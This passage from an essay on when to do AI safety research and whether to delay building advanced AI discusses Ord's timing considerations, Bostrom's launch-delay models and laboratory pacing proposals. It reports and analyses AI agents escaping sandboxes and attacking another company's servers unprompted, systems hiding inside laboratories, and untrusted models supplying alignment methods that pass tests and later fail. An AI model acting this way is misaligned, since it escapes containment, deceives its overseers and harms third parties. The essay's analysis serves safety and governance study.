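Someone can accept that safety measures must exist before a dangerous system does and still think work on them should start later. That requirement sets a deadline for the research, but the best time to do it depends on how much a year of work would achieve at different dates and who would be available to do it.

### Ord's five considerations

The philosopher Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote an essay in 2014 on when people should work on existential risks. He found one general reason to wait and four to start early.

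| Consideration | Favours | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Late work | People understand a problem better as it gets closer | Someone spends ten years on a part of AI that turns out not to matter |
| Course setting | Early work | The sooner people correct a wrong direction, the less effort they waste | Working out which risk deserves the most attention |
| Self-improvement | Early work | A lasting gain in skill pays off for longer | Taking a degree at the start of a career |
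| Growth | Early work | Some work produces more work later | An hour spent recruiting leads to a hundred hours of other people's research |
| Serial depth | Early work | Some steps cannot begin until others have ended | Building a skyscraper floor by floor |

Ord concluded that people should do different kinds of work at different times. In a survey he cited, the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and leading AI researchers said 2050. Because that was so far off, he thought research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. It could address the wrong danger, or later researchers might do it more easily with better tools. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was credible, or that helped the subject win academic respect and funding. Work on growing the field or setting its direction might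 be worth ten times as much if people did it right away.

### Six steps in four years

Ord was least sure about serial depth, but the claim that safety measures take time relies heavily on it. Suppose making a system safe takes six year-long steps, each of which needs the results of the one before. Researchers might first develop a reliable test for deception, then a training method that passes the test, then a way to tell whether the method still works on a larger model, and so on. If dangerous AI is four years away, they will be two steps short. Hiring more people won't help, because the team assigned to step five can't start until step four is finished. If the steps were independent, six teams could do them all in one year.

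Faster researchers would help more than extra ones. Suppose the work takes six steps of a year each, with half of each year spent on thinking and programming and the other half on experiments that nobody can speed up. AI that did the thinking and programming ten times as fast would cut each step to 0.55 years and the total to 3.3 years. Even if the thinking and programming were instant, the experiments would still take three years.

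Ord doubted that serial depth justified starting decades ahead, since the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. Some steps in AI safety also can't start early, because nobody can try a training method on a more capable model until somebody has built that model.

### Preparing for the early date

Ord later gave another reason to start early in an added note, crediting it to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. If they arrive soon, few people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's contribution will matter more.

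Cotton-Barratt (2015) quantified this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He argued that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher-year is worth about ten times as much when added to 100 as when added to 1,000.

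He compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that ("later"). The value of a little extra work on the first, divided by its value on the second, is

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. Researchers at the institute supplied estimates.

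| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the problem will receive, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

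This assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and both problems keep growing exponentially. The ratio is then the first median times the last, 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to be between the two. The inputs were very uncertain. Replacing the median of 10 with the lowest estimate, 1.4, cuts the first answer from 3.3 to about 0.5, and using the highest, 30, raises it to about 10.

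Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues against concentrating on scenarios in which AI arrives soon. If AI takes longer, people who work on safety can build more resources and understand the problem better before the critical period. The paper still argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most leverage if timelines are two to ten years, with direct research doing the most good towards the shorter end of that range.

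Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models the same choice for funders and recommends spending faster. When the median date for general AI is 2030 and the safety problem is easy, the model's best schedule does 37.6% better than spending at a constant rate. With a median date of 2050, the gain falls to 11.8%. If the problem is hard, the gains are only 12.3% for 2030 and 1.55% for 2050, since even well-timed spending often fails to solve it. The model deals poorly with research that other people pay for, and this weakness matters most if general AI is far off.

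### What became of "too early"

Sceptics used to object that it was too early to start safety research. Nearsightedness is the careful version of this objection, and forecasts in 2015 supported it. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon, and gave 1% as an example of a reasonable probability for the early scenario. He recognised that it would be hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that would probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

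The premise of the objection no longer holds. Cotton-Barratt's twenty years do not end until 2035, but a mathematician working with Claude has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers without being told to. A sceptic can still doubt that superintelligence is close, but researchers no longer have to guess what kind of system they will face, and they have real misbehaviour to study.

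The sceptics had a point about some early research. Much of the containment work assumed an oracle that answered a single gatekeeper through a narrow channel, but developers went on to build agents with tools and internet access. In 2014, Kutasov and colleagues could not have run their experiments on explaining ethical reasons to a model, because nobody had a suitable model to train.

Ord recommended about a decade of mostly recruiting and setting direction, followed by decades with more research on specific risks. The first decade ended in 2024. If dangerous systems arrive in the next few years, the second stage will be far shorter than he planned. Cotton-Barratt wanted people to insure against that outcome.

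### Leaving the research to AI

A better reason to wait now is that AI systems may soon do most of the research themselves. Three hundred people would take a decade to do 3,000 researcher-years of safety work. If an AI system could match one researcher, 10,000 copies of it would do the same amount in under four months. Anyone who had spent 2027 on a problem that those copies could solve in a week would have done better to work on something else.

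This is Good's proviso again, so the box would have to hold only until the research was done. A box that had to last eighteen months would not need to meet Yampolskiy's demand for software that stays free of bugs for a century.

The plan requires a period in which systems are capable enough to help with safety research and either still weak enough to contain or well behaved enough to trust. Suppose a system becomes useful for safety research at one level of ability and too dangerous to contain at a level sixteen times higher. If ability doubles every four months, the period lasts sixteen months. If systems become too dangerous before they become useful, there is no such period.

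AI that speeds up AI development also shortens the period. If progress doubles in speed, the sixteen months become eight. If safety research also doubles in speed, those eight months produce as much as the original sixteen would have. But if safety research becomes only 1.2 times as fast, they produce what used to take 9.6 months, or 60% as much. The plan's prospects therefore depend on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with everything else, and on steps that stay at human speed, such as reviewing results and deciding what to do about them.

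### How much safety a system needs

The amount of safety work that developers need to do also changes as AI improves. People sometimes call the extra resources needed to build a system safely rather than carelessly a safety tax. The tax for preventing a permanent loss of control may be fairly low for the first human-level systems. A system no cleverer than a person would struggle to build its own power base or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It might try to hide inside an existing laboratory and steer the laboratory's work, but that would be hard if the staff were looking for it.

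The tax may be low again for a very strong superintelligence, because by then people and earlier AI systems would have had a lot of practice aligning minds cleverer than their designers. They might have found general methods that needed little adjustment. The tax would peak with systems moderately more capable than people.

The need for safety research could be greatest when AI has automated some kinds of research but not others. Capabilities research is also most likely to outpace safety research then, because AI may give it more help. Developers can often measure a model's capabilities automatically, while deciding whether a model is safe takes judgement that nobody has reduced to a score. Before this period, both fields progress at roughly human speed. Long after it, AI may be good at both kinds of research, and the balance will depend on how developers divide their computing power.

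None of this is certain. A developer that automated safety research first could enter the dangerous period well prepared. AI might also help rival companies and governments reach agreements that would let them devote more resources to safety. But the estimate that early systems need few safety resources assumes that laboratories watch for systems hiding inside them, and in July OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company.

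### How much of the research AI already does

The period may be approaching quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

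*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time matters more for the length of the usable period, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR biased it by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

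AI is also contributing to this progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

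The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the full case is. But the result seems to have surprised the investigators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

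Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI is closer to doing all the research than he had believed, but is unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Extra AI labour has already doubled the speed of progress without a matching jump in computing power, which he takes to refute the strictest theories about bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't think people could cope with that. On the earlier example's assumptions, that speedup would cut a sixteen-month period to between five and eight months.

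*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research skill more directly, on eight open-ended problems like those that leading AI developers work on. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. The benchmark compared each model with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This efficiency measure has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

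Those results are impressive, but they depend on the measure. The models' final scores are still doubling only about every 14.6 months, with no recent change of pace. The efficiency figure comes from just eight problems, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn also gave the models their research problems, so the test did not measure their ability to choose good ones.

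### Research without a checkable answer

Models are much weaker at choosing which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong opinions, and estimated that another human researcher would agree with those opinions 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, since the experts may share the same mistakes, but nobody has a better one for research whose value will only become clear years later.

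Other fields show much the same pattern. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR's November update included a task close to safety research, designing new tests of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

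These weaknesses probably have a common cause. Developers train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming and mathematics, and they can't easily do the same for tasks where success is vague or takes years to confirm. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a clear acceleration on several measures but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

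In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do even in ordinary research. He compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap has been growing. This is a serious objection to anyone who expects a model with a 27-hour horizon to replace a researcher for three days, but a weaker one to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which concerns how fast the models improved rather than how long they can work alone.

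The gap in judgement could close, as many gaps did this year. While it lasts, models are likely to become good at escaping sandboxes before they become good at deciding whether an alignment method will work on their successors, because escape is easy to check. An agent either reaches the internet or doesn't. The July agents could already escape, and the results from *TASTE* suggest that current models are poor at judging whether an alignment method will work on their successors.

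A defender of late work can reply that taking over the world also requires judgement, so a model that chooses research badly might plan a takeover badly too. Even if such models escaped their sandboxes, developers could keep using them as long as they kept the ability to switch them off. This is plausible, and OpenAI did stop its agents. But the plan relies on recovering from escapes, which becomes riskier with each more capable model.

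### Whether people could use the help

Safety research from an untrusted system also poses the problem that Alice faced with her employers' new technology. The system might supply an alignment method that passes every available test and then fails on a more capable model. People can check a proof in Lean without trusting its author, but they can't check a claim about how a future system will behave in the same way. Researchers are developing methods for getting useful work from models they don't trust, but the keepers may not notice if those methods fail.

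Trusting the system instead would mean relying on current alignment methods, which its research is supposed to improve. Christiano warns that existing methods may break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they did, developers would lose the system's help while they still needed it.

People who expect AI to do nearly all the research still have a reason to do some themselves. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a usable period, in which AI does 100 times as much safety research as people have done by then, and a 30% chance of no such period. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, an extra unit of human research is worth 1/101 as much in the first case as in the second. Weighted by probability, its value is 0.7 × 1/101, or about 0.007, in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Nearly 98% of the expected value of that extra research therefore comes from the case with no usable period.

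The calculation treats human and AI research as interchangeable, so it leaves out human work that would make the AI's research more useful. People can develop tests that an automated researcher's results must pass, collect examples of good and bad proposals, as Baig and colleagues did, and train enough experts to review the results. If they left this work to the models, they would have to trust the models to define success. People have less reason to work on well-defined problems with an automatic score, since Chen and colleagues' AI agents can already make progress on those.

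Step 6 still holds in a weaker form. People may not need the measures that make a superintelligence safe before they build the first general AI, because that AI could help to develop them. But they would already need ways to contain the general AI, check its work and correct it, and those also take time to build.

The developer would also have to use the AI for safety research. The same systems could spend the period designing their successors instead, and a company that assigned half of them to safety would probably fall behind a rival that assigned none, unless something constrained both companies.

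## Should building wait until safeguards are ready?

A constraint on both companies would have to slow them down. If safety research is behind and can't catch up in time, the only way to have safeguards first is to build the system later. People who accept this still disagree about how long to wait and whether to do so before or after the first general AI exists.

### Calls for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want the longest delay. They think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so it would not help if only the careful developers stopped. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. The ban would also cover research into better algorithms, since these would let smaller, more easily hidden computers do the same work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,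 Bostrom (2026) notes that their proposed treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity do it safely.

A shorter appeal has attracted much wider support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

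The first condition is close to step 6 of the containment argument. The second is about consent, so alignment research could not meet it. The statement doesn't restrict general AI below superintelligence, so it works only if people can identify the boundary between the two and a permitted system can't become superintelligent by improving itself.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation could kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death adds up. A better surgeon might become available if the patient waits, but the patient might die first.

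The comparison works only for people who are already ill, so Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. He told readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thought it might be part of a more plausible one.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when

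(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The startling figure therefore depends on curing ageing.

### One case in detail

Even if launching now is better than never launching, waiting a few years could be better still. To find the best launch date, Bostrom also accounts for how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and halves every year, while people now alive face a 2.5% risk of death each year, equivalent to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The table applies his assumptions to five launch dates.

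| Launch after | Chance that a person is still alive | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100% | 20% | 1,120 |
| 1 year | 97.5% | 10% | 1,230 |
| 2.6 years | 93.7% | 3.3% | 1,271 |
| 5 years | 88.2% | 0.6% | 1,232 |
| 10 years | 77.9% | 0.02% | 1,099 |

The figure in the third row is the chance of being alive (93.7%) times the chance of a successful launch (96.7%) times 1,400, plus the two and a half years that people live on average while they wait. This is the best launch date, and it matches the 2.6 years that Bostrom gives for this case. In the first year, safety work removes ten percentage points of risk, far more than each person's 2.5% chance of dying during that year. By 2.6 years the risk is falling by only about 2.3 points a year, and further waiting loses more expected years of life than it gains. Waiting ten years would be slightly worse than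 not waiting at all.

Bostrom then changes how much a year of life is worth. He discounts later years by 3% annually, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it, and counts each additional year for less the more years a person has already had. The table adds these changes one after another, for the case above and for a case with higher risk and very slow safety progress.

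| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 50% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Wait 2.6 years | Launch at once |
| Later years discounted by 3% annually | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 29.1 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | Wait 1.9 years | Launch at once |
| Additional years also worth less and less | Wait 2.3 years | Wait 4.4 years |

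In Bostrom's model, the best length of delay hardly depends on how people value future years if safety research is fast, but it changes by decades if the research is slow. At a 3% discount rate, the promised 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 of today's years, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. An even chance of 33 or nothing is therefore worse than a certain 18, but the gamble becomes the better choice again if the later years are twice as good. So when safety research is slow, the model gives little guidance to anyone unsure how to value a very long life.

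### Hurry, then pause

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Before general AI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk that general AI kills everyone at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the AI arrives, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% a year for five years. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 14% in the first period and to about 10.5% in the second. After that, another year of work would remove only half a percentage point, so the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years, with the 10.5% risk remaining.

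Because the burst of safety progress comes only after the system exists, building it sooner can also be better. Suppose general AI would normally arrive in five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then. If developers could skip those five years, the best plan for a starting risk of 20% would be to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take their time before deploying it.

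The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. When Bostrom adds safety tests to this schedule and assumes nobody knows the starting risk, the average wait rises from 3.9 to about 5 years and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. With somewhat faster progress in the later years, tests shorten the wait instead. He says tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

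### Holding the system during the pause

In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch. During the pause, researchers run and probe the system in "constrained environments", and the model includes no chance that it escapes. The model therefore assumes that containment works at the stage where, according to the containment argument, it is likely to fail. Bostrom does consider that the pause itself might be dangerous, but the dangers he lists are new bioweapons, drone swarms and war. Doubling the ordinary death rate to represent them cuts the 1.3-year pause to 6.6 months.

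An escape risk would not usually make pausing worse than launching at once, since a launch releases the system anyway. Suppose 20% of such systems would cause a catastrophe if released, and half of those would escape at the very start of the pause. The overall risk would be

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.5% ≈ 15%,

compared with 20% for an immediate launch and 10.5% with a perfect box. The leaky box wastes half the benefit of the pause, but the pause is still worth having.

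If containment is unreliable, the advice to hurry suffers more. Five years of safety work before the system exists, at Bostrom's slower rate of 5% a year, would also reduce the 20% risk to about 15%, and nobody would have to contain anything in the meantime. However, about 12% of people now alive would die during those years, so hurrying may still be better by Bostrom's accounting.

Companies also use finished systems internally before launching them. Bostrom acknowledges that deployment may be gradual and thinks his reasoning still applies. In July, however, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI was still using only internally. They did their damage during what his scheme would treat as the pause. Using the system to speed up safety research makes it harder to contain, because a research assistant needs tools, computing power and people who act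 on its results.

### If future generations count

Much of the discussion under the forum version was about ethics rather than containment. Jan Kulveit objected to combining a person-affecting view with a narrow measure of welfare, because people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a count of their own healthy years leaves this out. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

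Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that governments do far more for living citizens than for people who might exist in later ages. One of his defenders cited a survey in which participants, asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive has a pleasant life.

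The best time to build depends heavily on which outcomes count. If only humanity's long-term survival counts, deaths from ageing are no longer a reason to hurry, and the danger of waiting is extinction from some other cause. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, balances the risks in this way. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that other causes carry, for illustration, a 0.1% annual risk of extinction.

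| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people now alive | About 8 months | 18.6% |
| Humanity's survival, other extinction risk of 1% a year | About 8 years | 8.7% |
| Humanity's survival, other extinction risk of 0.1% a year | About 29 years | 0.9% |

Bostrom left this analysis for later work, though his 2003 paper on the subject held that even very long delays could be worth it if they reduced existential risk. A person who cares about both present and future people would fall between the rows, and giving the future even modest weight lengthens the wait considerably.

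### What the laboratories propose

The leading companies now say that AI is advancing too fast, though none of them proposes to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the speed-up from AI-assisted research and the July attack as his reasons. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about aligning dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom also holds that time is worth most once there is a capable system to study.

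In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait and is delaying one large training run by six weeks.

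In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delays these measures would cause. If applied to every improvement from January 2027, the longer waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. The delayed training run would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they are much shorter than the 1.3 years in Bostrom's scenario, which he reached even though he counted every death from old age as a reason to go faster.

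Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that after the second essay he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes a limit on capability instead of a waiting period. He wants companies to track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Falling perplexity shows that pretraining, the stage in which models first learn to predict text, is producing stronger models. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' chains of thought. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration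 in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, so models may soon reach any fixed limit.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed, on Anthropic's behalf, the idea of using perplexity to limit pretraining, and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he found three drawbacks, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on perplexity but scored 137 on Anthropic's scale of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also make a model's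 perplexity look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Comparing companies would also be difficult. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than the alternatives, including caps on the computing power companies may use for AI research.

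These proposals come from companies that profit from moving fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by staying in front to set a good example, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to move faster. Both points are reasons not to let the companies decide how long the delay should be, though neither makes the proposals wrong.

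### Rivals, hardware and bad pauses

The most common objection to delay is that someone else will keep building. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could make good use of its lead by taking extra precautions, and that this kind of pause has few side effects because it ends when a competitor catches up. But the lead is currently a few months at most. A national moratorium could last longer, though it might drive the work abroad or into military programmes. An international moratorium would also cover rivals, if governments could detect cheating. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle.

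Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan depends on China's response, and if the pause failed to persuade China, it would use up part of the American lead. But according to Mowshowitz, even Amodei accepts that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

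A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose better chips and algorithms together triple what developers can do with a given budget each year. After a two-year ban on large training runs, the first new run could be nine times as powerful as the last, with no intermediate systems for people to learn from. Christiano's hopes for learning about alignment depend on gradual progress, which such a jump would eliminate. Pachocki's limit could have a similar effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use the time to find better ways to train models. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban avoids most of this problem by also covering chips and algorithms, but it is much harsher, and research on algorithms would be very hard for governments to police.

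Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Badly written rules could produce paperwork instead of safety, and strict enforcement could require a dangerous amount of state power. A temporary pause might also become permanent, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, even as others died.

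Most of these objections apply to particular pauses, and Bostrom says his analysis does not support any specific policy. A clear condition for ending a pause would help with several of them. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could resume once they had a new monitoring method that met an agreed standard. The 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus but does not specify how many scientists would have to agree.

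## At what stage do current rules require safeguards?

No government has ordered AI developers to wait until safeguards are ready. Instead, companies and lawmakers have written rules that require particular safeguards at particular points in a model's life. Many of these rules take effect only when a developer releases a model to customers. Such rules would have applied too late in July, when, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's agents escaped during internal tests.

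The leading developers each have a voluntary safety framework: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025). All three set thresholds of dangerous ability and describe the protections a model needs at each one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says such frameworks laid the groundwork for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.

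| Stage | Company policies | Laws and codes in force | Proposals in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | OpenAI wants safety documentation before it continues any major reinforcement learning run, but is still writing the rules | EU: notify the European Commission on learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation | SAFE AI Act draft: the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
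| During training and testing | OpenAI: offline training, and safeguards for models at its Critical level. Google DeepMind: some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level | EU Code: lighter risk checks at set points in development | SAFE AI Act draft: government evaluators inside companies |
| Before internal use | OpenAI and Google DeepMind: some safeguards for large-scale internal use. Anthropic: a public analysis within 30 days of finding a much riskier model | California: a published plan that covers risks from internal use | SAFE AI Act draft: the same evaluators |
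| Before outside release | All three: safeguards against misuse at certain thresholds | California: a public report on the model. EU Code: a full risk assessment | MONITOR Act: government approval |
| After release | Monitoring, and Anthropic's risk reports every three to six months | California and EU: reports of serious incidents | SAFE AI Act draft: liability for unintended actions that harm others |

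### Before and during training

OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model with High ability in a dangerous field, such as hacking, needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not worked out what the Critical safeguards should be when it published the current version in 2025.

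OpenAI needed these safeguards in 2026, when it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in its models. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety framework and tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required.

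OpenAI has since moved some of its requirements earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

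In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details for research. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Many of the July agents were supposed to be offline too, so the automatic stop is probably a more important change than the offline training.

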